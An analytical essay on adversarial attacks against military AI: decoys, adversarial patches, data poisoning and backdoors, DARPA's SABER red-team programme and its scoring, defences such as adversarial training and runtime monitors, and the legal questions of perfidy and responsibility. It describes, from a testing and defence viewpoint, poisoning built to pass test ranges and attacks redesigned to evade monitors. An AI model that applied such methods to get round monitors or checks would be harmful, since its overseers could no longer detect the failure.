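Chinese military authors write openly and in detail about attacking an opponent's AI, which they call "counter-AI warfare", according to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025), by Peter Singer and Tye Graham. In May 2025 the armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily, advised attacking an enemy's data, algorithms and computing power at the same time. Attacks on data include coatings and emitters that give one vehicle the radar, heat or even engine-vibration signature of another. Attacks on algorithms use inputs designed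 to exploit a model's weak points. Attacks on computing power include striking data centres and flooding the airwaves with noise to tie up the enemy's processors. A 2024 study by Chinese military researchers also lists backdoors and data pollution as methods of attack.

Chinese forces practise more traditional methods. In an exercise at Zhurihe, in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of units that were not there. The other side's sensors and AI-assisted targeting were fooled, and that side revealed its own positions by firing. The exercise controllers ruled that it had lost more than half of its fire units. The account does not separate the software's mistakes from those of the people using it. In August 2023, a Chinese drone regiment also trained its pilots to tell real targets from false ones.

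Chinese companies advertise inflatable radar vehicles, camouflage that works against several kinds of sensor, and generators of false radar targets. The advertisements do not show that the armed forces have bought these products, and none of the products requires access to an enemy's model. The public record shows training with decoys, but only interest in backdoors and crafted inputs.

Chinese officers also fear such attacks on themselves. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 journal articles from 2024 and 2025. Some of the articles' writers worried about backdoors in China's own systems, others about fake signals, maps and videos, and one group had developed a way to rate how vulnerable each system is. Wang and colleagues caution that journal articles may not reflect what units do. For example,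 they found concepts for using AI to speed up battlefield decisions but no concrete applications.

Russian writing available in English covers attacks on models much less. Fink (2021), in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*, reviews an article by Major General V. M. Burenok in Military Thought, the journal of the Russian General Staff. Burenok lists nine military uses of AI, including cyberattacks and propaganda, and five obstacles to developing it. As Fink summarises it, the article gives no method for deceiving an opponent's AI. One article from 2021 cannot represent all Russian thinking, especially after years of war. Russian troops have put tyres on bombers and stripes on trucks without any published theory. The most elaborate Chinese ideas have no known use in combat.

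### Are computed attacks worth the trouble?

One view is that cheap decoys make computed attacks unnecessary. Using tyres or plywood requires no knowledge of the enemy's model, and a good decoy fools the analyst as well as the software. The experts Kunertova consulted seem to lean this way. They thought the most likely attacks on military AI were blinding sensors, spreading confusing information, cutting undersea cables and spying on suppliers, and they rated people as more vulnerable than data, algorithms or computing power. Their rankings are opinions, but they fit the wartime record.

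The opposing view is that computed attacks become more rewarding as armed forces come to rely on a few shared models. Much of Ukraine's visual AI builds on the same public detector, and the Pentagon's staff use a handful of commercial language models. An attacker pays once to develop an attack and can then use it against every system with the same weakness:

cost per success = (F / n + c) / s,

where F is the development cost, n the number of vehicles that carry the pattern, c the cost of applying it to each one, and s the share of encounters in which it works.

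In an example with invented numbers, a decoy costs $1,000 and works half the time, so each success costs $2,000. A computed pattern costs $2 million to develop and $100 to apply, and works in 20 percent of encounters. If it is applied to 1,000 vehicles, each success costs $10,500, so the decoy is much cheaper. On 10,000 vehicles, each success costs $1,500, which is less than with the decoy. But if the enemy's drones were divided equally among five unrelated models and the pattern worked against only one, that cost would rise to $7,500. The 20 percent success rate may also be too high for today's printed patterns.

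Sharing a model also helps the defender, because one fix can protect every system that uses it. An attack on a shared model is therefore most useful before anyone notices it, and an enemy who had developed such an attack might save it for the first days of a major war. If so, a long peace without these attacks would be little evidence that enemies can't carry them out.

On present evidence, the case for using cheap decoys against battlefield cameras is stronger than the case for computed patterns. The argument about shared models is more persuasive for poisoning, since a backdoor in a widely used base model could reach many systems without anyone having to paint vehicles. Greater autonomy would make computed patterns more useful, because their garish designs are a handicap only when people are watching.

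Trials with captured vehicles and drones could show whether computed patterns confuse detection software more than ordinary ones do. If ordinary stripes of the same size worked as well on the recovered software, computing the patterns would be a waste of money. Finding a pattern that defeated one army's detector but not others would greatly strengthen the case for computed attacks, especially if that army's hit rate had fallen when the pattern appeared. Finding the same hidden trigger in several systems built on one base model would be strong evidence of poisoning.

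## How can a military test whether a system will withstand an enemy?

A military has to attack a system to learn whether it will withstand an enemy. The attackers must adapt to the system's defences and work in conditions close to those in the field. Average accuracy, which developers usually report, is the wrong measure because it reflects performance under conditions that arise by chance. DARPA's SABER programme began work in 2026 on a red team that will attack American ground vehicles and drones in this way, but it has not published any results.

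### What 300 trials without a failure show

Suppose a drone's software recognises its target in all of 300 trials, with the weather, light, height and background picked at random. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. Field tests are rarely that large. At the same confidence level, ten flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent.

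An enemy does not choose conditions at random. The software might always fail when a vehicle with a striped cover stands in low sun, a combination that comes up once in 1,000 random trials. There is a 74 percent chance that 300 trials would never include it. An enemy who discovered the weakness could issue striped covers and move only at dusk, and the software would then fail every time. The two failure rates are:

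average failure rate = sum over all conditions of (how often the condition occurs × failure rate in that condition)

worst-case failure rate = highest failure rate in any condition the enemy can bring about.

The worst case is an upper limit, since a real enemy may never find the weakest point.

Testers would need about 3,000 random trials for a 95 percent chance of finding the striped cover. Searching is quicker if they start from conditions in which the software's confidence drops and vary them until the software fails. But a search can make a system look worse than it is. If testers try ten conditions ten times each, and the true failure rate is 10 percent in all of them, there is about an even chance that at least one condition will show three or more failures by luck. Testers should therefore repeat the worst condition with fresh trials before reporting its failure rate.

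### What to settle before the test

The Software Engineering Institute advises testers to begin by stating the attacker's goal, realistic capabilities, and knowledge of the system. For a reconnaissance drone, the attacker's goal might be to make the drone's detector miss a parked launcher. The attacker might have two soldiers, one hour and $500 of materials, and know which public detector the developers started from but not the final weights. A system that passes this test might still fail against an attacker who has captured one of the drones. A drone that will fly over enemy territory therefore also needs a test in which the attacker has the weights.

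Hiding a launcher from a detector and creating a false one need separate tests, because tuning the detector to resist one attack can weaken it against the other.

The institute also wants evaluations to be adaptive, meaning that each one builds on earlier results and represents a motivated adversary. The attackers should study the defence and design an attack to defeat it. Otherwise, a defence can look much better than it is, as happened with the 13 published defences that researchers later broke.

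Other testers should also be able to reproduce the result, which is difficult outdoors because sun and wind change between runs. Testers can alternate attacked and unattacked runs on the same day, record the conditions, and include runs with an ordinary pattern the same size as the computed one, as Shrestha and colleagues did.

### From GARD to SABER

An earlier DARPA programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), worked mainly on defences. At its launch, DARPA (2019) criticised existing defences for being designed against specific attacks defined in advance. GARD's researchers publicly released their tools, including a virtual testbed called Armory. According to DARPA (2021), Armory lets researchers run known attacks against a defence, then change the scenario and see whether the defence still works. DARPA also lists a software library for attacking and defending models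 and a dataset for repeatable research on adversarial patches. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that the programme was due to wind down in fiscal 2024 and that DARPA had already given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

A virtual testbed can repeat an attack thousands of times at little cost, but it cannot show whether soldiers could put up a patch before a drone arrives, or whether an intruder could reach the training data. SABER is meant to test those steps too, because earlier work was "overly focused on the model", according to SABER's manager, Bastian, in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*.

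SABER's red team can combine physical objects such as printed patches, attacks based on machine learning, network intrusion, and electronic warfare. It might break into a vehicle's computer to copy the model's weights, use them to compute a patch, and print the patch on material that resists glare. Bastian's call for proposals allows any way into the system, but the attack must work through the AI. The red team may alter a model so that the vehicle steers the wrong way, but it may not take over the steering directly. This rule separates weaknesses in AI from ordinary hacking, although a real enemy would use whichever kind of attack was easier.

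In another example from the call, an intruder poisons the retraining data so that the model does badly in one environment "while still performing well on test ranges". A force that always tested at the same ranges would approve that model.

The red team begins without passwords, planted backdoors or model weights, and has to gain whatever access it needs. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the agency will compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. It does not define "hidden-box", but the bidder who asked had called it "no box", which suggests an attacker who cannot even query the model. The comparison could show how much secrecy protects a real military system, which RAND measured only on tiny pictures of cars and dogs. DARPA will also experiment with attacks that are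 hard to notice and with poisoned training data.

SABER does not cover language models, so its results will have little bearing on staff assistants. The red team will tell the systems' owners what it found, but DARPA says that making those systems more robust is also outside the programme. Someone else will have to check whether any repairs work against attackers who know about them.

#### Contractors and schedule

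Three companies have contracts worth up to about $12.6 million in total. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a procurement record, shows 51 bids and an award of up to $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin for work from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. BAE Systems' $3.9 million contract starts on the same date, according to the award notice for Bastian's programme. Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract in May to lead the development of physical attacks and take part in field tests. DARPA may award more contracts, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

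The companies supply tools and expertise, and a government team attacks systems that other government projects have developed. The following schedule counts the 24 months from February 2026.

| Months | Dates | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | February to May 2026 | Preparation |
| 5–13 | June 2026 to February 2027 | Ground-vehicle exercise |
| 14–22 | March to November 2027 | Drone exercise |
| 23–24 | December 2027 to January 2028 | Final reports and handover |

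Each exercise includes four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. If the programme has kept to this schedule, the team had attacked the ground vehicle three times by the end of November 2026. Detailed results may never become public, because participants need a secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish.

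#### The two exercises

In the first exercise, the red team tries to lower a self-driving vehicle's average speed as it crosses rough ground to a goal. The vehicle will probably carry ordinary and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, radar and a laser scanner, so fooling one camera may achieve little. One bidder assumed the vehicle would come from RACER, a DARPA off-road programme, but DARPA's answer did not confirm this. RACER's vehicles drive without satellite navigation or mapped routes and had finished their final tests by January 2026, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026).

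The second exercise pits the red team against small rotary-wing drones on reconnaissance and strike missions. The drones will probably have only ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team tries to reduce the share of missions the drones complete.

Speed and mission success are easy to measure, but they do not distinguish harmless failures from dangerous ones. A vehicle loses speed when it stops in front of a painted board, but may lose none when it fails to recognise a soldier and drives on. A strike drone fails its mission whether it flies home without striking or hits a bus. To judge the danger to people, testers would have to count collisions and strikes on the wrong object separately from these measures.

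### SABER's score

SABER measures the red team's effectiveness with a single number:

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC).

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a vehicle slowed from 10 metres per second to 6 has a P of 0.6. T is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and C is its cost. DARPA will use results from the baseline experiment to scale T and C between zero and one. The weights a, b and c sum to one and may differ between the two exercises. A higher R means a more effective red team, and the target is to raise it 10, 20 and then 40 percent above the baseline.

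The choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two attacks. The table compares a strong attack, a weak but cheap one, and doing nothing, for which P is 1 and time and cost are both zero.

| Attack | P | T | C | R with equal weights | R with a = 0.8, b = c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Weak and cheap | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.50 | 1.33 |
| None | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.00 | 1.25 |

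With equal weights, the weak attack outscores the strong one, and doing nothing outscores both. If b and c are equal, the strong attack outscores the weak one only when a is above 0.4, and outscores doing nothing only when a is above about 0.47. No red team would submit an empty attack, but a team that wanted a high score could focus on attacks that are quick, cheap and nearly useless.

For the same reason, the team could reach the 40 percent target without doing more harm to the vehicle. With equal weights, an attack with P at 0.9, T at 0.5 and C at 0.4 scores 1.67. Cutting T to 0.2 and C to 0.15 raises the score by 44 percent, to 2.40, while the vehicle drives as fast as before.

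DARPA says it designed the score to show a range of trade-offs rather than to pick a single best attack, and Bastian's slides plot performance, time and cost on separate axes. That plot would be more useful to a commander than R, because a slow, expensive attack that stops every vehicle still matters if the enemy needs it only once, on the first day of a war.

The slides are also inconsistent about how to score the drones. They define P as performance under attack divided by normal performance, but for the drone exercise they list mission failure rate under attack and mission success rate in normal conditions. If drones normally complete 90 percent of missions and an attack makes 60 percent fail, dividing failure by success gives a P of 0.67. A stronger attack that makes 90 percent fail gives a P of 1, which lowers the red team's score. Using the success rate in both conditions, as the definition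 requires, gives 0.44 for the first attack and 0.11 for the second. The call for proposals, dated the same day, says that P lies between zero and one and that the red team will try to reduce the drones' success rate, so the failure rate on the slides is probably a mistake.

Small samples could matter more than either problem. If drones complete 18 of 20 normal missions and 12 of 20 under attack, P is 0.67, but the true value could plausibly be from about 0.45 to 0.98. With equal weights and the strong attack's T and C, R could then be from 1.8 to 2.6. An apparent improvement of 10 or 20 percent between experiments could easily be due to chance.

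### Three defences and what they leave uncovered

#### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack the model while they train it. For each training image, the computer first looks for the change that does most harm, then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway:

choose the weights that minimise the average, over all training images, of the largest L(f(x + d), y) for any change d of size at most e.

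This is expensive. If the computer takes ten steps to find each harmful change, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

Training a classifier to resist attacks helps, but only partly. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10, the collection of pictures that RAND used, and it remained 74 percent accurate when an attacker could change every pixel by about 3 percent of its range. An ordinary classifier would get almost every picture wrong under such an attack. But the pictures are tiny, and the classifier still misread about a quarter of them after many researchers had worked on this benchmark for years.

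Adversarial training protects a model best against the kind of change that developers trained it on. A model hardened against faint changes to every pixel may still fail when a few pixels change completely, as with a patch. Testers should therefore use attacks that the developers did not train the model on, such as moving the reflectors that RAND's retrained radar model had learned to handle.

#### Certified robustness

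Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's output for a given input. The linear classifier from the first section is an example. Its total was 0.5, and its 100 weights each had an absolute value of 0.1, which add up to 10. If no input moves by more than e, the total can fall by at most 10 × e, so the label cannot change as long as e is below 0.05. The enemy in that example succeeded with a shift of 0.06, which is above this limit.

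Large neural networks are too complicated for such direct sums. One widely used method, randomised smoothing, has the model classify many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the most common answer. If at least a share q of noisy copies would receive that answer, it cannot change for any alteration whose overall length is below

s × Φ⁻¹(q),

where s is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With s at 0.25 and q at 99 percent, the limit is 0.58. Because the system estimates q from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee also carries a small chance of error.

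A printed patch far exceeds that limit. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels in three colours changes 7,500 numbers. If each number changes by half its range, the overall change has a length of about 43, roughly 75 times the certified limit.

Other proofs deal with patches directly. PatchCleanser, which Chong Xiang and colleagues published in 2022, masks different parts of the picture in turn and checks whether the answers agree. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it guaranteed a correct answer for 62 percent of images against any square patch covering 2 percent of the picture. In an aerial image, though, a vehicle may fill less than 2 percent of the picture, so a mask large enough to cover the patch could also cover the vehicle.

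A certificate also covers only changes to the input of the model that the developers examined, not tampering with the model's weights. It guarantees that small changes to the input will not change the output, but that output may still be wrong. For example, if a model already labels a school bus as a launcher, the certificate guarantees only that it will keep doing so when the input changes slightly.

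#### Monitoring in use

A monitor checks the system in operation and raises an alarm when something looks wrong, such as an implausible movement or two sensors that disagree. Unlike the other two methods, it might detect an attack that nobody foresaw. But the monitors tested against the patterned umbrella and in Panda's spoofing simulations did badly against attacks redesigned to evade them.

False alarms limit how sensitive a monitor can be. If a monitor checks a drone every second and 1 percent of checks raise a false alarm, it will raise about 12 in a 20-minute flight. Operators would soon ignore it, and if the drone turned back at each alarm, it would almost never finish a mission. The safe response also depends on the system. A drone can abandon a strike, but if an air-defence battery stops firing whenever its monitor raises an alarm, an enemy can disable it simply by triggering alarms.

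### What to require before fielding

A tester should ask for results by condition and by type of error, not just an average. For a strike drone, the report should show how often the red team made it miss a target, how often it made it attack the wrong object, and which conditions produced the worst results. The military should set the acceptable limits before the test, because people tend to find reasons to accept a system they have already paid for.

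The test should cover the complete system, including its sensors, communication links, retraining process and operators. If operators normally have 86 seconds to review a target, they should have the same time in the test. If the system combines data from several sensors, testers should attack more than one at once. A scan that finds no backdoor should count as only weak evidence that there is none.

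Flying a drone in every condition would be too expensive, so testers could search for weak points in a simulator and use real flights to confirm the worst ones. To show with 95 percent confidence that the drone fails less than 1 percent of the time in one condition, they would need about 300 flights in that condition without a failure. Sixty flights without a failure would show only that the rate is below about 5 percent. The test report should then give the 5 percent figure, so that a commander can decide whether the drone is safe enough to use near a town.

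After the developers repair a weakness, the red team should attack again with full knowledge of the repair. Otherwise, nobody knows whether the repair removed the weakness or only blocked the attack that revealed it. SABER's exercises do not require this retest.

### When does an update need a new test?

Any change that could alter the model's inputs, or how it responds to them, can make earlier test results unreliable. The amount of new testing should depend on the change.

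| Change | Sensible new test |
|---|---|
| New menu or map display, with no effect on the AI | Ordinary software checks |
| New confidence threshold | Rerun recorded attacks and count both kinds of error again |
| Retrained weights | Rerun recorded attacks, then compute new ones against the new weights |
| New base model or data supplier | Full test, including a search for backdoors |
| New camera, lens or onboard chip | Field test with physical attacks |
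| New terrain, height or kind of mission | Field test under those conditions |
| Signs that the enemy has a copy of the model | New test in which the attacker has the weights |

Rerunning recorded attacks takes little work, and a testbed such as Armory can do it automatically, but the average failure rate can hide new weaknesses. Suppose the old and new versions of a system each fail on 50 of 1,000 recorded attacks. The new version may have fixed 40 of the old failures and introduced 40 others, which nobody has yet defended against. The tester should therefore examine every attack that works only on the new version.

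A full test would often take too long. SABER plans nine months for each exercise, while an enemy may change its camouflage every month and the force may need an updated model within days. The force could release the update after the automatic checks but restrict its use until the red team has finished attacking the new version. For example, it could require a pilot with a working video link to confirm each strike.

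## Who is responsible when an enemy causes the error?

Both sides can be responsible. The force that fires must verify its target even if an enemy has tampered with its software, and an enemy who uses that software to kill civilians is attacking them under the law of war. Scholars disagree about cases where an enemy can foresee harm to civilians but does not seek it. No treaty deals specifically with attacks on AI, so scholars have to reason from older rules.

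### Distinction and precautions

Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it but accepts some of its rules as customary law, which binds every state.

The principle of distinction requires armed forces to attack only military objectives, such as soldiers and tanks. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting (Corn, 2023, *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*). Under the customary duty of precaution, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not (Human Rights Watch, 2026, *Iran*). Attacking a military target is also prohibited if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain.

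These rules do not forbid honest mistakes. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances at the time, so a crew facing an incoming missile may check far less than planners who have studied a building for months. If attackers are still unsure whether a school or house is a military target, the Protocol requires them to presume it is civilian.

Software cannot apply a legal term like "feasible" directly. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes a tension between the law's open-ended terms and the clear parameters that AI requires. No treaty sets a confidence threshold, so someone has to choose one.

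### Does a known weakness call for more checking?

What a commander knows about a model helps determine which checks are reasonable. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, a legal study of deliberate attacks on military AI, Kwik (2024) argues that a system's owner must take account of an enemy's foreseeable actions and reduce the resulting risk to civilians.

The earlier detector made 95 true reports and 9 false ones on a known battlefield. If reviewers keep all the true reports and let through one false report in ten, about 1 percent of the approved targets are wrong. A commander might then learn from captured documents that the enemy has found a pattern that triples the false reports to 27. The same review would now leave almost 3 percent of approved targets wrong. To get back to 1 percent, reviewers could let through only one false report in thirty. The law sets no numerical limit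 on such errors, but a commander who changes nothing after learning of the pattern is knowingly accepting about three times the risk.

Responsibility should depend on what a force should have known as well as what it did know. Otherwise, a force could avoid blame by never testing its models and so never learning of their weaknesses. Human Rights Watch takes this approach to the Minab strike.

Kwik holds owners responsible only for manipulation that they could foresee and identify. Any force can now foresee printed patches and injected prompts, because researchers have published many examples. But an owner might have a good defence if competent testing failed to find a well-hidden backdoor.

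### Hiding a tank, or making it an ambulance

Armies may lawfully deceive each other, and Article 37 of the Protocol gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The article also bans killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intent to betray that belief. Soldiers who pretend to surrender and then open fire commit perfidy. If such tricks became common, troops would stop trusting white flags and red crosses, and people who were really surrendering or wounded would die.

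A pattern that makes a detector miss a tank is a ruse, because it hides the tank as paint or netting would, without making it look legally protected.

A pattern that makes the detector label the tank an ambulance is harder to judge, and much depends on what the tank does next. If it only retreats, Kwik would call this "simple perfidy", an undesirable practice that falls short of the war crime. If it drives up to enemy soldiers and kills them, it has done the kind of harm that Article 37 covers. If it fires and misses, it has done no such harm, and Corn argues for an offence of attempted perfidy to deter such acts. The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, and they dispute how Article 37 defines the harm required.

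Scholars also disagree about whether anyone can betray the trust of a machine. In 2024 Kwik preferred to read the rule as protecting only human trust, because a model merely executes its programming. But in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), he and two colleagues consider it perfidy if a false signal makes a system hold its fire as the law requires and the enemy exploits that restraint to kill.

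Their main argument is that the more reliably a drone spares ambulances, the more an enemy gains by imitating one. If the law allowed such imitation, armies would have a reason to build drones that ignored signs of protection. Reading the rule to cover deception of a machine also fits its purpose better, since wounded people in a real ambulance need the drone to hold its fire whether or not a person is watching. In many practical cases, a reading that requires a person to be deceived gives the same answer, because an operator who sees the label "ambulance" and calls off the strike has been deceived too.

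Intent would still be hard to prove. An enemy usually cannot see the label the other side's model produces. A tank crew may know only that drones leave a certain pattern alone, and so think of it as camouflage. But engineers who had captured the drone's software could test patterns until the model labeled one "ambulance", and the record of those tests would be strong evidence of intent.

A related trick makes software detect dozens of nonexistent civilians around an arms depot, so that a strike appears disproportionate. The law forbids armies to use real civilians as shields. Kwik doubts that this ban covers the trick, because it puts no civilian in danger, though he accepts that others could reasonably disagree.

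### Making civilians look like combatants

The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, presents a fictional massacre based on the 3D-printed turtle described earlier. A vendor hands out turtle figurines at a market in an occupied town. The occupier's automatic sentry guns mistake the figurines for rifles and shoot dozens of villagers on their way home.

If the enemy intended this, handing out the turtles was itself an attack on civilians and violated the Protocol, because the enemy chose the victims even though the guns belonged to the occupier. Kwik's view here agrees with the Oslo Manual, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, and with William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law.

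They part ways when the enemy's aim is less direct. The table shows who would have the attacker's duties in each case.

| What the enemy wants or expects | Oslo Manual | Boothby | Kwik |
|---|---|---|---|
| To choose what the weapon hits | The enemy | The enemy | The enemy |
| To turn the weapon away from its target, wherever it then strikes | Depends on intent | The weapon's owner | The enemy, if harm is foreseeable |
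| Foresees indiscriminate fire but does not seek it | Apparently the owner | Not addressed separately | The enemy |

Who legally counts as the attacker matters because only an attacker has to weigh whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. An enemy who is not legally attacking must still take constant care to spare civilians, and may not send a weapon out of control in a crowded street. But if neither side accepts that it is the attacker, neither might weigh the harm. The Oslo Manual accepts that when both sides are contesting control of a weapon, it may be impossible to hold either responsible.

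Kwik takes the stricter view because the enemy knows about the manipulation, while the weapon's owner often cannot detect it in time. The objection to his rule is that it could burden people who are only defending themselves. During the Second World War, Britain fed Germany false intelligence reports that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods instead of its intended targets. Boothby calls this kind of redirection a "parry" and leaves the attacker's duties with whoever launched the weapon. Under Kwik's rule, Britain would probably have had to weigh the harm to those neighbourhoods if it could foresee where the bombs would fall. That seems a reasonable requirement for a government, and it would not necessarily have made the deception unlawful.

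Timing also affects whether the interference counts as an attack. Someone who poisons a model may not know where its owner will use it months later, so Kwik thinks poisoning is less likely to count. A backdoor is the most likely to count, because the enemy controls when and where the error happens by choosing when to show the trigger.

The weapon's owner is still responsible for its own conduct when an enemy is guilty of causing the error. In the turtle story, the occupier might be blameless for the first shots if no reasonable test could have revealed the weakness. But if its soldiers saw villagers falling and left the guns on, they would have broken the duty to suspend an attack. The occupier also needs to keep the guns' logs, which may be the only evidence of what the software detected.

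Decision-support systems complicate this further, because a person sees the manipulated output and decides whether to strike. The Lieber Institute article leaves open whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the corrupted advice, and whether the enemy could foresee that the operator would do so. Automation bias makes it more likely that the answer to both questions is yes, which would increase the enemy's share of the blame and could reduce the operator's, but would not reduce the blame on the commanders who gave that operator 86 seconds per target.

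### American rules

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It also requires realistic tests of whether autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons work against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures, so testing them only on ordinary images would not be enough.

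The directive covers weapon systems. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes software that finds, cues or prioritises targets as part of the weapon, so it applies to some decision aids, but not to a separate platform such as Maven. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want to extend the directive to such platforms, with one named person accountable for each engagement and a legal review of the software as a "means or method of warfare". Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that decision support and autonomous weapons raise different problems, so a criticism of one does not always apply to the other. That is a reason to be cautious about extending the existing rules unchanged.

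In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy that puts speed first. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Officials must remove obstacles in several areas, including "test and evaluation and certification". The memo also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", which prevents suppliers from imposing tighter limits.

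The case for the strategy is that slow adoption also leads to deaths if an opponent has better AI. But the unclassified memo does not require testing models against deliberate manipulation or discuss harm to civilians. Thirty days is about a ninth of the time SABER allows for one exercise. Directive 3000.09 is policy, not statute, so on the memo's wording the board could waive parts of it. The board cannot waive the law of war, and a commander who uses an untested model still has to take every feasible precaution.

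Congress has moved in the other direction. Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 provides for a Cross-Functional Team for Artificial Intelligence Model Assessment and Oversight to develop a standard framework for assessing the Pentagon's models. The board cannot waive this section because it is a statute. Rosen and Anderson-Samways ask for more money for testing until the framework is ready. The section's value will depend on whether the framework includes tests against attacks that adapt to a model's defences.

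NATO's rules are broader but less strict. The alliance's 2021 AI strategy commits members, including the United States, to six principles, among them lawfulness, accountability and reliability. These principles apply to military AI in general, so they cover decision support. NATO also warns in the strategy that adversaries will try to exploit flaws in allied systems. But the principles are political commitments and set no test that a system must pass. Annett argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering* that the American emphasis on fast decisions tends to make agreement with such multinational norms a lower priority.

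### How lawyers judged the Minab strike

The legal findings on the strike that hit a school in Minab show how outsiders judge precautions after an error. Human Rights Watch concluded in March 2026 that the United States had violated the laws of war by relying on outdated data, even if nobody meant to hit a school. It compared the strike with the military's earlier practice, which included using several intelligence sources, consulting teams that advised on the civilian surroundings, and confirming that a target was lawful before approving a strike. American forces had taken these steps before, so it is hard to argue that the steps were infeasible for a fixed building.

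The evidence was also easy to find. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch, according to the Chinese broadcaster CCTV's summary of American reports on the Pentagon's inquiry. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated entries. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in intelligence. The staff and the company may each have thought the check was someone else's job, but the attacking force, not its software supplier, has the legal duty to verify.

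In September the UN fact-finding mission went further and found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, as Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports. The mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile aimed at the neighbouring base, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and the report is not legally binding.

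An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, so even a precise strike can be indiscriminate if nobody has properly identified the building it hits. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) writes that the mission blamed a reckless failure to verify the target, but thinks it could have made a more convincing case.

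A state can breach its duty of precaution, and owe compensation, without any individual having committed a crime. For individuals, the central question is whether they acted recklessly. Human Rights Watch counts serious violations as war crimes if someone commits them deliberately or recklessly, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar view of recklessness in 2003. The US military has required more than recklessness. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, US military investigators found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but denied that this was a war crime, because the crew had not meant to hit a hospital. At Minab, the bypassed alerts could be evidence of recklessness if the people who dismissed them understood the risk, but negligence would be a better description if they saw the alerts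 as routine noise.

The American government has not answered these findings in detail, and its reported statements do not address how anyone verified the target. In March the White House promised to release the full investigation and said President Trump would accept its conclusions (Dawn, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" because the school sat on an active cruise missile site (The Yeshiva World, *CENTCOM Chief*, 2026). If that is true, there may have been a lawful target nearby, but planners would still have had to identify the school and weigh the lives of the children in it. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse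 America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). When the mission published its report, the White House and the State Department attacked the credibility of the UN Human Rights Council, which had set it up.

If an enemy had planted the false entry in the target database, that enemy would have been attacking the children under any of the scholars' views. But the United States would still have faced much the same questions about its own precautions, because the same checks would have exposed a planted entry as easily as an old one.
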